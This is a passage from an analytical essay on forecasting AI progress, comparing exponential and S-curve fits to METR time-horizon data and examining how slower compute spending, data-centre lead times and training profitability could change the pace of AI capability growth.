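The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that repeats every year. For a forecast ten years ahead, the sum is $10 + 100/5 = 30$ with five years of data and about 13 with 33 years. The longer record cuts the typical error by a third, but most of the remaining error comes from future shocks.

They tested this on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version implies, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by a similar one. After correcting for that, they gave solar modules a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. With their parameters, the median price forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents per watt,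 down from 82 cents, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to a little over a dollar.

These results favour extrapolating a trend over guessing when it will change. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts unreliable overall. For horizons up to 11 years, Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for progress to fall short of the forecast. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though they had fewer technologies to test.

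But the sample favours technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the full period. One of these was nuclear power, which became two or three times more expensive while experts kept forecasting about a third of its actual cost. Someone forecasting in 1970 couldn't have known to exclude nuclear power. The data also came largely from published experience curves, and people rarely publish a curve for a product that failed.

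AI is hard to compare with the technologies in this collection because the studies track the cost of a fixed unit, such as a watt of solar capacity. The closest AI equivalent is the price of reaching a given test score, which falls five- to tenfold a year. The fastest of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing, became about 57% cheaper each year, or a little over twofold. Technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger random shocks, and for DNA sequencing a typical shock was as large as a year's average progress. If AI follows that pattern, its prices could stay on trend on average but be far from it in any particular year. The studies also offer little evidence about the largest training runs, whose growth depends on budgets as well as unit costs.

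### When a new method replaces an old one

Several kinds of engine produced the long rise in aircraft speed. Piston engines with propellers took the record from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 in 1939. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and the fastest piston aircraft on record, in 2017, was only 13% faster than the one from 1939. Jets took the official record to 976 km/h in 1945 and past 3,300 by 1965. The speeds of piston aircraft alone follow an S-curve that leveled off around the Second World War, while the overall record kept climbing for another generation.

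*The real cost of sequencing* describes the growth of computer hardware in the same way, as several overlapping S-curves from different innovations. An invented example shows how smooth the total can be. Suppose four methods each follow a logistic curve, and each has ten times the ceiling of the one before and reaches its midpoint ten years later:

| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Method D | Total | Total without D |
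|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.6 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 15 | 10 | 50 | 7 | 0.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 20 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 6 | 184 | 178 |
| 25 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 676 | 609 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 924 | 759 | 1,793 | 1,034 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 6,103 | 1,103 |

With all four methods, the total grows by a factor of between 2.7 and 3.9 in every five-year period, which would look exponential in most real data. Yet growth from method A has almost stopped by year 10, and growth from method B by year 20.

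The last column leaves out method D. In year 20 the total is only 3% lower without it, so nobody could tell from the total that the next method was missing. By year 30, growth has nearly ended. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about this situation, but a forecaster who looked at the methods separately would have seen some sign of the slowdown in advance. By year 25 method C has reached half its ceiling, and the important question is whether a newer method is growing.

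The example assumes that a successor arrives every ten years, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. A faster kind of aircraft engine existed, but nobody wanted to pay for a piloted plane that used it. Chip makers, however, kept replacing one transistor design with another for decades because there was a huge market for each new one.

AI has already had at least one handover of this kind, to reasoning models, which have improved more than twice as fast on Epoch AI's index as non-reasoning models. A forecaster who had studied only the older kind of model could have correctly described its slower progress and still badly underestimated the leading systems. Forecasts could also be too high if reasoning models approach a limit before anyone finds their replacement.

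## Fitting an S-curve to AI progress

Some researchers have looked for the next slowdown by fitting an S-curve to the results of past AI systems. METR's time horizons are well suited to this because they have no maximum score. If the time horizons level off, either AI progress has slowed or METR has run short of hard enough tasks.

### Why the ceiling is hard to see

A logistic curve with ceiling $K$, early growth rate $r$ and inflection point $t_0$ has the formula

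$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

Long before $t_0$, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve almost coincides with the exponential $E(t) = K e^{r(t-t_0)}$. Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives

$$\frac{N}{E} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r(t-t_0)}} = 1 - \frac{N}{K}$$

The logistic therefore falls short of its matching exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has already reached. If the early doubling time is four months, the approach to the inflection point looks like this:

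| Share of ceiling reached | Logistic value when the exponential gives 10 hours | Months until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 hours | 27 |
| 5% | 9.5 hours | 17 |
| 10% | 9.0 hours | 13 |
| 20% | 8.0 hours | 8 |
| 33% | 6.7 hours | 4 |
| 50% | 5.0 hours | 0 |

If measurements scatter by about 10%, an S-curve can't be told apart from an exponential until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, and by then the inflection point is only about a year away.

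METR's measurements vary by far more than that. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two in either direction. At its inflection point, a logistic curve is at half the value of the exponential it initially follows, so a system could have reached that point and still be within the exponential's error bars. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the exponential's value were 12 hours, a logistic value of 5.3 hours would be inside that interval, even though the logistic would already be 56% of the way to its ceiling.

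Averaging over several models reduces the error. If four models had independent errors, a factor-of-two error would shrink to a factor of about 1.4, small enough to reveal a shortfall of roughly 30%. But the errors aren't independent, because all the models attempt the same tasks. Shared errors cancel out in a comparison of two models only if the unusual tasks affect both equally, which isn't always the case. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%.

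Estimating the height of the ceiling is harder still. The ceiling equals the current value divided by the shortfall, so a horizon of 12 hours with a shortfall of 20% implies a ceiling of 60 hours. A shortfall of 10% implies 120 hours, and no shortfall implies no ceiling. METR cites this sensitivity to small differences in the data as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve. METR also calls the logistic a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That claim is too strong, because a logistic with a distant ceiling is practically an exponential and fits just as well. The data can't rule out such a curve, though they give no reason to prefer it.

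### A single curve that bends in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, whereas Kwa and colleagues at METR had reported that a logistic fit put it far in the future. The average squared error was 27 for Ge and colleagues' logistic curve, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

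Those two errors are not comparable. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise the squared error in minutes, while METR chose its exponential to minimise the squared error in the logarithm of minutes. An example shows how much this matters:

| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: 20 seconds predicted, 2 seconds measured | 0.09 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5: 151 minutes predicted, 137 minutes measured | 188 | 0.009 |

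When error is measured in minutes, missing GPT-5 by a tenth counts about 2,000 times as much as missing GPT-2 by a factor of ten. When it is measured in logarithms, the GPT-2 miss counts almost 600 times as much as the GPT-5 miss. The scores of 27 and 340 are in minutes, so the logistic won on the scale it had been fitted to. It also had three adjustable constants, while the other curve had two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. A better test would fit both curves on the same scale and then compare their predictions for models left out of the fit.

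The choice of scale probably also explains why their inflection point came so early. A fit to horizons in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons had risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the fit placed the inflection point there. On a logarithmic scale, the long rise from two seconds also affects the fit, and that rise looks much more like an exponential.

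The R² of METR's exponential is misleading too. The exponential explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (an R² of 0.98), but most of that variation is easy to explain because the horizons span a factor of several thousand. If the newest of the 15 models had fallen to half its predicted horizon, R² would have dropped by only about half a percentage point. A high R² is therefore very weak evidence against a recent bend.

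The single curve implies a ceiling that later models can test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the fit places in June. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of about 137 minutes. If the curve was slightly below that in June, its ceiling is around four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December, seven weeks before the paper's date, had a horizon of about five hours, but it was not among the 15 models used in the fit.

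### Two curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues offered a separate model with a reason for the slowdown. They divide a system's ability into base ability, which comes from larger models and better data, and reasoning ability, which comes from training a model to work through intermediate steps. The time horizon $h$ of a system released on date $d$ is then

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

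Here $b$ and $r$ are logistic curves for base and reasoning ability, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants, and $r$ is zero for a system without reasoning. The two abilities multiply because reasoning adds little to a weak base model and much to a good one. On these curves, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

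They fitted this model to the record of which tasks each system completed, not to the horizons. They also tried exponential curves and flexible splines in place of the two logistic curves. The average squared errors were 204 squared minutes for the logistic version, 512 for the splines and 2,875 for the exponentials. These three errors are easier to compare because the researchers fitted all three versions to the same outcomes. But the errors are again based on minutes, so they depend mostly on recent models. The researchers also didn't fit the curves by minimising this error, which may be why the splines did worse than the logistic curves despite being much more flexible.

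Their theorem explains how a series of plateaus can look like an exponential. Take $k$ technologies, each following a logistic curve, with inflection points spaced evenly at a distance of $\alpha$ (at least 2), and multiply them:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Before any technology reaches its inflection point, every factor grows as $e^x$, so the product of $k$ factors grows as $e^{kx}$. Each time a technology passes its inflection point, its factor soon levels off and the growth rate falls by one. With three well-separated technologies, the product grows as $e^{3x}$, then $e^{2x}$, then $e^{x}$, and then hardly at all. Ge and colleagues prove that after the last inflection point, the product is always at least a quarter of its ceiling.

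The plateau follows from assuming a fixed number of technologies. The theorem shows that growth can look roughly exponential and still end, but it doesn't show that researchers will fail to find technology $k+1$. Ge and colleagues agree that they built in this assumption, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely another breakthrough is.

The theorem also describes growth that slows at every step, whereas AI's growth sped up when reasoning arrived. The fitted formula allows for this speedup because it has a 1 inside the brackets. Until reasoning appears, the bracket equals 1 and only base ability drives growth. After that, the bracket grows too, and the total can rise faster for a while. This makes the model fitted to METR's data more plausible than the simplified one in the proof.

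The forecast from the two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, whereas the single curve should have fallen below the exponential in 2025. The two-part forecast is also an extrapolation from the early part of a curve, since the newest system in the data came out more than six months before the predicted inflection point for reasoning. As METR warned, small changes in such data could change the predicted ceiling a lot.

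Ge and colleagues say continued exponential growth is plausible, and that they want to show that forecasts of it are fragile, not make a rigorous forecast themselves. In the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, they also call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. That version's title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is much more confident than its argument.

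### What METR measured next

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, 16 days after the date on the preprint. After fixing an error that had inflated recent results by up to a fifth or so, it put the model's horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes. METR also calculated the horizon in several other ways:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
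| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes lowers its horizon, which seems backwards. This happens because occasional failures on very easy tasks make METR's formula fit a shallow curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction for task lengths lowers the horizon because people overestimated the length of some tasks that look very long. METR considers that correction very uncertain.

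Comparing these figures with the four-hour ceiling would be unfair because METR had meanwhile expanded its set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 137 minutes to about three and a half hours. But on any set of tasks, a logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point, so if it was close to the curve, no later system should exceed about seven hours on the expanded set.

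Opus 4.6 is above that limit by the standard method but close to it, or below it, by the more cautious ones. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, is much more clearly above it, with a horizon that METR put at "at least 16 hours", more than twice the limit. Given the warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, the exact value means little, but the single curve could fit only if the true horizon were less than half of METR's lower figure. The claim that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025 is therefore almost certainly wrong.

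The doubling times are further evidence against it. On a logistic curve, growth slows from the beginning, so the doubling time can only lengthen. METR's has become shorter:

| Source of estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| Greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
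| METR, expanded tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| METR, January 2026 | previous nine months | about 3.5 months | 11× |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The last row is calculated from a remark by one of the time horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), that horizons had risen about sixfold in nine months. The same author complained that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. The periods overlap and the task sets differ, so the acceleration is less certain than it looks from the five rows. Still, all the more recent estimates show faster growth than the long-run one.

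Changes of pace should also be interpreted cautiously, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A system whose ability rises steadily would pass through that range quickly, and its time horizon would seem to surge. They don't dispute the exponential growth itself, but they point out that difficulty could also rise unusually slowly or quickly somewhere among longer tasks, in which case METR's chart could jump or bend without any change in the underlying rate of progress.

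The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview show that the two-part model's forecast was too low. A doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes gives about 6 hours in June 2026, or 9.5 hours after allowing for the new tasks, and Mythos Preview was already well above that. METR's long-run exponential was too low by the same amount, since the two forecasts are identical before July 2026. The results don't test the plateau in the two-part model, because METR measured both AI models before that date.

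In the two-part model, the horizon can also only a little more than double after the inflection point for reasoning, so its ceiling is very roughly 19 hours on the expanded set. That is just beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

Forecasters who expected exponential growth to continue also underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours. By early March, she considered her forecast much too conservative. Mythos Preview passed 15 hours with more than seven months left in the year.

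So Ge and colleagues' argument about fragility has held up better than either of their curves. Exponential forecasts based on the same data were also far off, though these missed because growth was faster than the old trend.

### Results from the autumn of 2026

Only later measurements can test the predicted slowdown in July. On 20 November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems and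 considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is evidence against a plateau that began in July, at least for work that a computer can check automatically, but it's not very strong. With error bars of a factor of two, a gentle bend in the curve would still be hard to see after five months. The poor results on judgement show that ability is lower on such tasks, but only repeated measurements could show whether it has stopped rising.

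METR also examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. It saw no evidence of serious limits on algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

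An acceleration would contradict both S-curves, which predict a slowdown, but outsiders can hardly check this one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index covers easy-to-verify tasks, and METR warned that the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow.

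Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizon measurements use the wrong tasks, because tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut problems. He cites internal OpenAI data that suggest much shorter horizons on real work. He says OpenAI's horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

Some of the data are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports how often AI agents completed research tasks on their own. METR's formula makes it possible to convert these success rates into time horizons. The odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$, so two success rates at two task lengths are enough to find both $h$ and $\beta$. Using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives:

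| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied $\beta$ | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because success now falls off more gradually with task length. This calculation is very rough, because it extrapolates from two groups of long tasks to much shorter ones, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. But it shows how Naam could be right about slow growth in the 80% horizon even if the 50% horizon kept growing almost as fast as before.

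Naam's point about the level still looks sound. A 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October is far below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured in the spring. The gap is a good reason not to use METR's horizons as a guide to what AI can do in an office, but a lower level is not evidence that progress is nearing a ceiling.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats the Wharton paper by Ge and colleagues as the worst example of people seeing a plateau too early, worse than the forecasts for solar power. That criticism is fair to the single curve but too harsh on the two-part model, which included a mechanism and a date that was still five months away.

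Alexander thinks anyone who predicts a plateau should either explain the process behind the trend or accept Lindy's law as the default. One way to derive the law is to assume that an observer arrives at a random moment in a trend's life. Suppose the trend has lasted $T$ years out of a total of $L$, so that $u = T/L$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within another $t$ years if $L$ is less than $T + t$, which means that $u$ is greater than $T/(T+t)$. The chance of this is

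$$1 - \frac{T}{T+t} = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

This probability is one half when $t = T$, so the median forecast is that the trend will last as long again as it already has. The mean forecast is infinite because the formula leaves a large chance of extremely long durations, so "on average" has to mean the median.

Alexander's 22% chance that the trend will end within two years depends on starting the clock in 2019. Starting it in 2024 raises the chance to 50%. The later date fits his own rule better, because he says the clock should start when the trend last changed shape, and METR's doubling times suggest that this happened around 2024, when growth sped up.

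That change was an acceleration, so the rule's 50% is the chance of any change in the trend's shape, not just a plateau. Someone who applied the rule in 2023 and read "the trend will end" as "growth will slow" would have been wrong about the direction, which the rule doesn't specify. If a speed-up and a slowdown are equally likely, which there is no strong reason to assume, the chance of a slowdown within two years is about 25%, almost the same as Alexander's figure.

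The assumption that we analyse a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People mostly analyse a trend after it has become famous, which usually takes a while. They may also look more closely when they think it is about to break. It's hard to say in which direction these habits bias the result.

The rule is more useful for checking how much evidence a plateau forecast needs. When Ge and colleagues published, the two-part model implied a bend within about five months. Lindy's law would have put the chance of a change of shape in that time at about 6% counting from 2019, or 23% counting from September 2024. The forecast wasn't absurd, but with chances that low, a fit to 15 models with wide error bars shouldn't have persuaded anyone that the bend was coming.

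Better evidence would come from the process that produces the growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It gives as the reason that developers have been devoting a rapidly growing share of their compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That share can't grow forever. Suppose, for illustration, that reinforcement learning uses 5% of a developer's training compute and grows 20-fold a year while the total grows fivefold. Its share rises to 20% after one year and 80% after two. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow hardly any faster than the total, so progress that depended on the extra growth should slow, even if total compute keeps growing as fast as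 before.

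## Estimating what happens if spending slows

Slower growth in total compute would have a wider effect than a limit on reinforcement learning, because developers use compute for every kind of training and for the experiments that lead to better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much such a slowdown would reduce the growth rate of METR's time horizons.

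### From compute growth to task length

In their model, a system's time horizon $h$ depends on its training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, $A$. They take the relation to be a power law with exponent $s$:

$$h = k\,(AC)^{s}$$

Researchers raise $A$ by running experiments, which use an amount of compute $E$. Improvements may also get harder to find as $A$ rises, so the model has

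$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-b}E^{\lambda}$$

Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{-b}E^{\lambda}$. This can stay constant only if $A$ grows $\lambda/b$ times as fast as $E$. If the compute for training and the compute for experiments both grow at a rate $g$, the time horizon grows at a rate

$$g_h = s\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{b}\right)g$$

Whitfill and colleagues put $s$ at 0.454 and $\lambda/b$ at about 0.95, so the factor in front of $g$ is about 0.89. Because that factor is constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

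Suppose compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year, which is roughly what better hardware would provide on its own. The growth rate would drop by a factor of 4.8, from 1.61 to 0.34. A time horizon that used to double every 7 months would double about every 33 months.

The researchers checked the power law on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two public model families whose members differ in training compute but share their training methods. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation within families and tests, and 94.9% after they corrected for models with too little or too much data for their size. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains seem to shrink a little at the highest levels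 of compute.

This check supports the first equation but not the second. Models in one family share the same algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether better algorithms require more compute. The forecast depends heavily on that assumption:

| What drives better algorithms | Doubling time once compute grows 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 33 months |
| Compute and researchers, with staff still growing 1.6-fold a year | 23 months |
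| Neither: algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year | 13 months |

The second row uses figures from an appendix in which Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model. They calculate that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, and conclude that researchers make little difference. That is true for a modest slowdown, but for one this deep, including researchers shortens the doubling time by ten months. The 3.5 in the last row is the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. We can't tell from past data which row is right, because compute, staff and algorithms all grew together, as production and time did for solar panels.

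The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. The first system to complete one-month tasks with 50% success would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

Longer tasks face longer delays because more of the necessary doublings happen after the slowdown. As an invented example, suppose the time horizon is 16 hours and doubling every four months when compute growth drops from fivefold to 1.4-fold. In the main model, the doubling time rises to 19 months:

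| Target | Doublings needed | Time without a slowdown | Time with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 2.1 years |
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 5.4 years |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 2.3 years | 11 years |

An 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than a 50% horizon, so it needs at least two more doublings to reach the same target. After the slowdown, those doublings take more than three years. In a variant of the model where extra compute gradually helps less, AI becomes able to do even one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

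Several of the paper's inputs are out of date, and so are the dates 2029 and 2033. It assumes the seven-month doubling time, which is longer than METR's recent estimates. The compute path uses only OpenAI's 2025 projections for itself, but Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon is well above the old trend.

The assumption of a fixed ratio between compute growth and horizon growth is also in doubt. Horizons started doubling faster without training compute growing correspondingly faster, and METR was confident that faster compute growth didn't cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If something else can speed up progress, it may also sustain progress when compute growth slows.

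### Lead times and the plans for 2027

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute would soon grow more slowly even if investors remained willing to pay. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but at larger scales somebody has to build data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories:

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
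| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Investors prefer to see returns from one round of investment before they pay for a much larger one, so longer lead times also mean longer waits between rounds. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, though elsewhere in the same article it gives eight months and allows that it could be four. OpenAI's compute was then worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay that to about 2035. One extra year per tenfold increase would account for only about two years of that five-year delay, so most of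 it depends on the waits accumulating from round to round.

OpenAI's spending has not slowed as predicted. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. That is about 3.1-fold growth, compared with 2.2-fold in the original argument. The power capacity of its data centres tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and it plans to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, only slightly slower than before.

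Spending by the companies that build most of the data centres is also still rising. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In January they planned to invest at least $640 billion over the year, and by October they had raised that to $720–740 billion.

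Lead times did affect some companies. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Anthropic avoided a wait by renting Colossus 1, a finished data centre that xAI had built in 122 days. A developer can grow quickly this way if somebody else already has the computers, but renting doesn't add to the worldwide supply, which still depends on construction times. Epoch AI was therefore too early about the leading developers, though it may still be right about worldwide supply.

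Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects its capital spending to rise significantly in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion that year, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports. If this covers the same four companies, their spending would rise by about 60%, and with hardware that improves 1.4-fold, they could buy about 2.2 times as much computing power as in 2026.

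Investors seem less sure. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of −$45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. Their investments exceeded the cash their businesses brought in, so they need lenders, shareholders or savings to cover the difference. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). A fall in share prices makes the next round of data centres more expensive to finance, though it doesn't cancel those already under construction.

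Even if spending stopped growing, compute growth would slow only gradually. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was new. If companies spent the same amount on chips each year, and those chips improved 1.4-fold a year, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. If spending halved and stayed at that level, the stock would still grow about 1.5-fold in the first year. These figures ignore worn-out chips, but they show why a sudden drop in growth from fivefold to 1.4-fold is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

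Keeping up the current pace would be much harder. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold annual growth requires total spending to rise about 2.9-fold a year, even after allowing for better hardware. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, just under 1% of world output, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

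### When more training stops paying

A company might also slow its spending because a larger model would earn less than it cost. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a monopolist that chooses its model's size, its training data and the number of tokens it sells. Each customer buys only if the model is good enough for their purpose. A better model therefore attracts more customers and supports a higher price, but it costs more to train and, if it is larger, more to run.

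The result depends on how fast the price that customers will pay rises with quality. Hao and Merrill take a logarithmic relation as their default, so that each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. In their most generous case, the price rises in proportion to quality. They then calculate upper bounds on how fast a profit-maximising company would increase its training spending, assuming that algorithms keep improving threefold a year:

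| How price rises with quality | Hardware improves 1.37-fold a year | Hardware stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| With the logarithm of quality | 4.1× a year | 3.0× |
| In proportion to quality | 7.6× | 4.7× |

They conclude that the fivefold growth in training compute exceeds these bounds in every case except the most generous one with improving hardware.

That comparison is flawed because the bounds apply to training costs in dollars, while the fivefold growth is in operations. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which is below the default bound of 4.1. The warning about hardware is sounder, because if chips stopped improving, fivefold growth in operations would need fivefold growth in spending, which is more than either figure in the last column.

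Spending can stay below an upper bound and still be unprofitable. The model also assumes that AI doesn't help to improve AI, and it leaves out competition. A company that fears losing its customers to a rival may train a larger model than a monopolist would.

If a company has already used all the training text it can get, the best model size no longer depends on the price of compute. Better chips then make the same training run cheaper, so the most profitable amount to spend on training falls as hardware improves.

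### Slower progress that continues

None of these limits has to stop progress. When spending levels off, compute still grows exponentially because hardware gets cheaper. If capability rises with the logarithm of resources, as Altman suggested, it then keeps rising linearly, but more slowly than before.

On one version of this argument, progress slows to about a third of its current rate sometime between 2029 and 2032, once AI has reached most of its potential customers. An improvement as large as that of the past two and a half years would then take about eight years. Users might see several disappointing releases in a row and conclude that AI had reached a limit, even though the relation between resources and capability hadn't changed.

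A threefold slowdown is plausible. If raw compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.4-fold, it would slow by a factor of 4.8. If better methods kept arriving at their old rate, total progress would slow by a factor of only about 1.9. The actual slowdown probably lies between these figures, because research on methods uses some of the same compute but doesn't depend on it entirely. A threefold slowdown would reduce the growth of Epoch AI's index from 14 points a year to about 5.

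As chips get cheaper, a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model every year. Most technologies don't improve this way when their inputs get cheaper. Cheaper aluminium, for example, doesn't by itself produce a better aircraft engine. Chip performance per dollar has grown much faster than the economy, so AI could keep improving noticeably after its market stopped expanding.

The estimate is weak because it assumes that hardware would keep improving at its old pace of 1.4-fold a year. That pace has depended on a growing market for chips, and AI now makes up much of that market. If AI companies stopped increasing their orders, chip makers might cut their research, and hardware would then improve more slowly. Tim Dettmers, whose essay Hao and Merrill discuss, expects hardware progress to stall anyway because of physical limits.

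### Whether AI research could replace growth in spending

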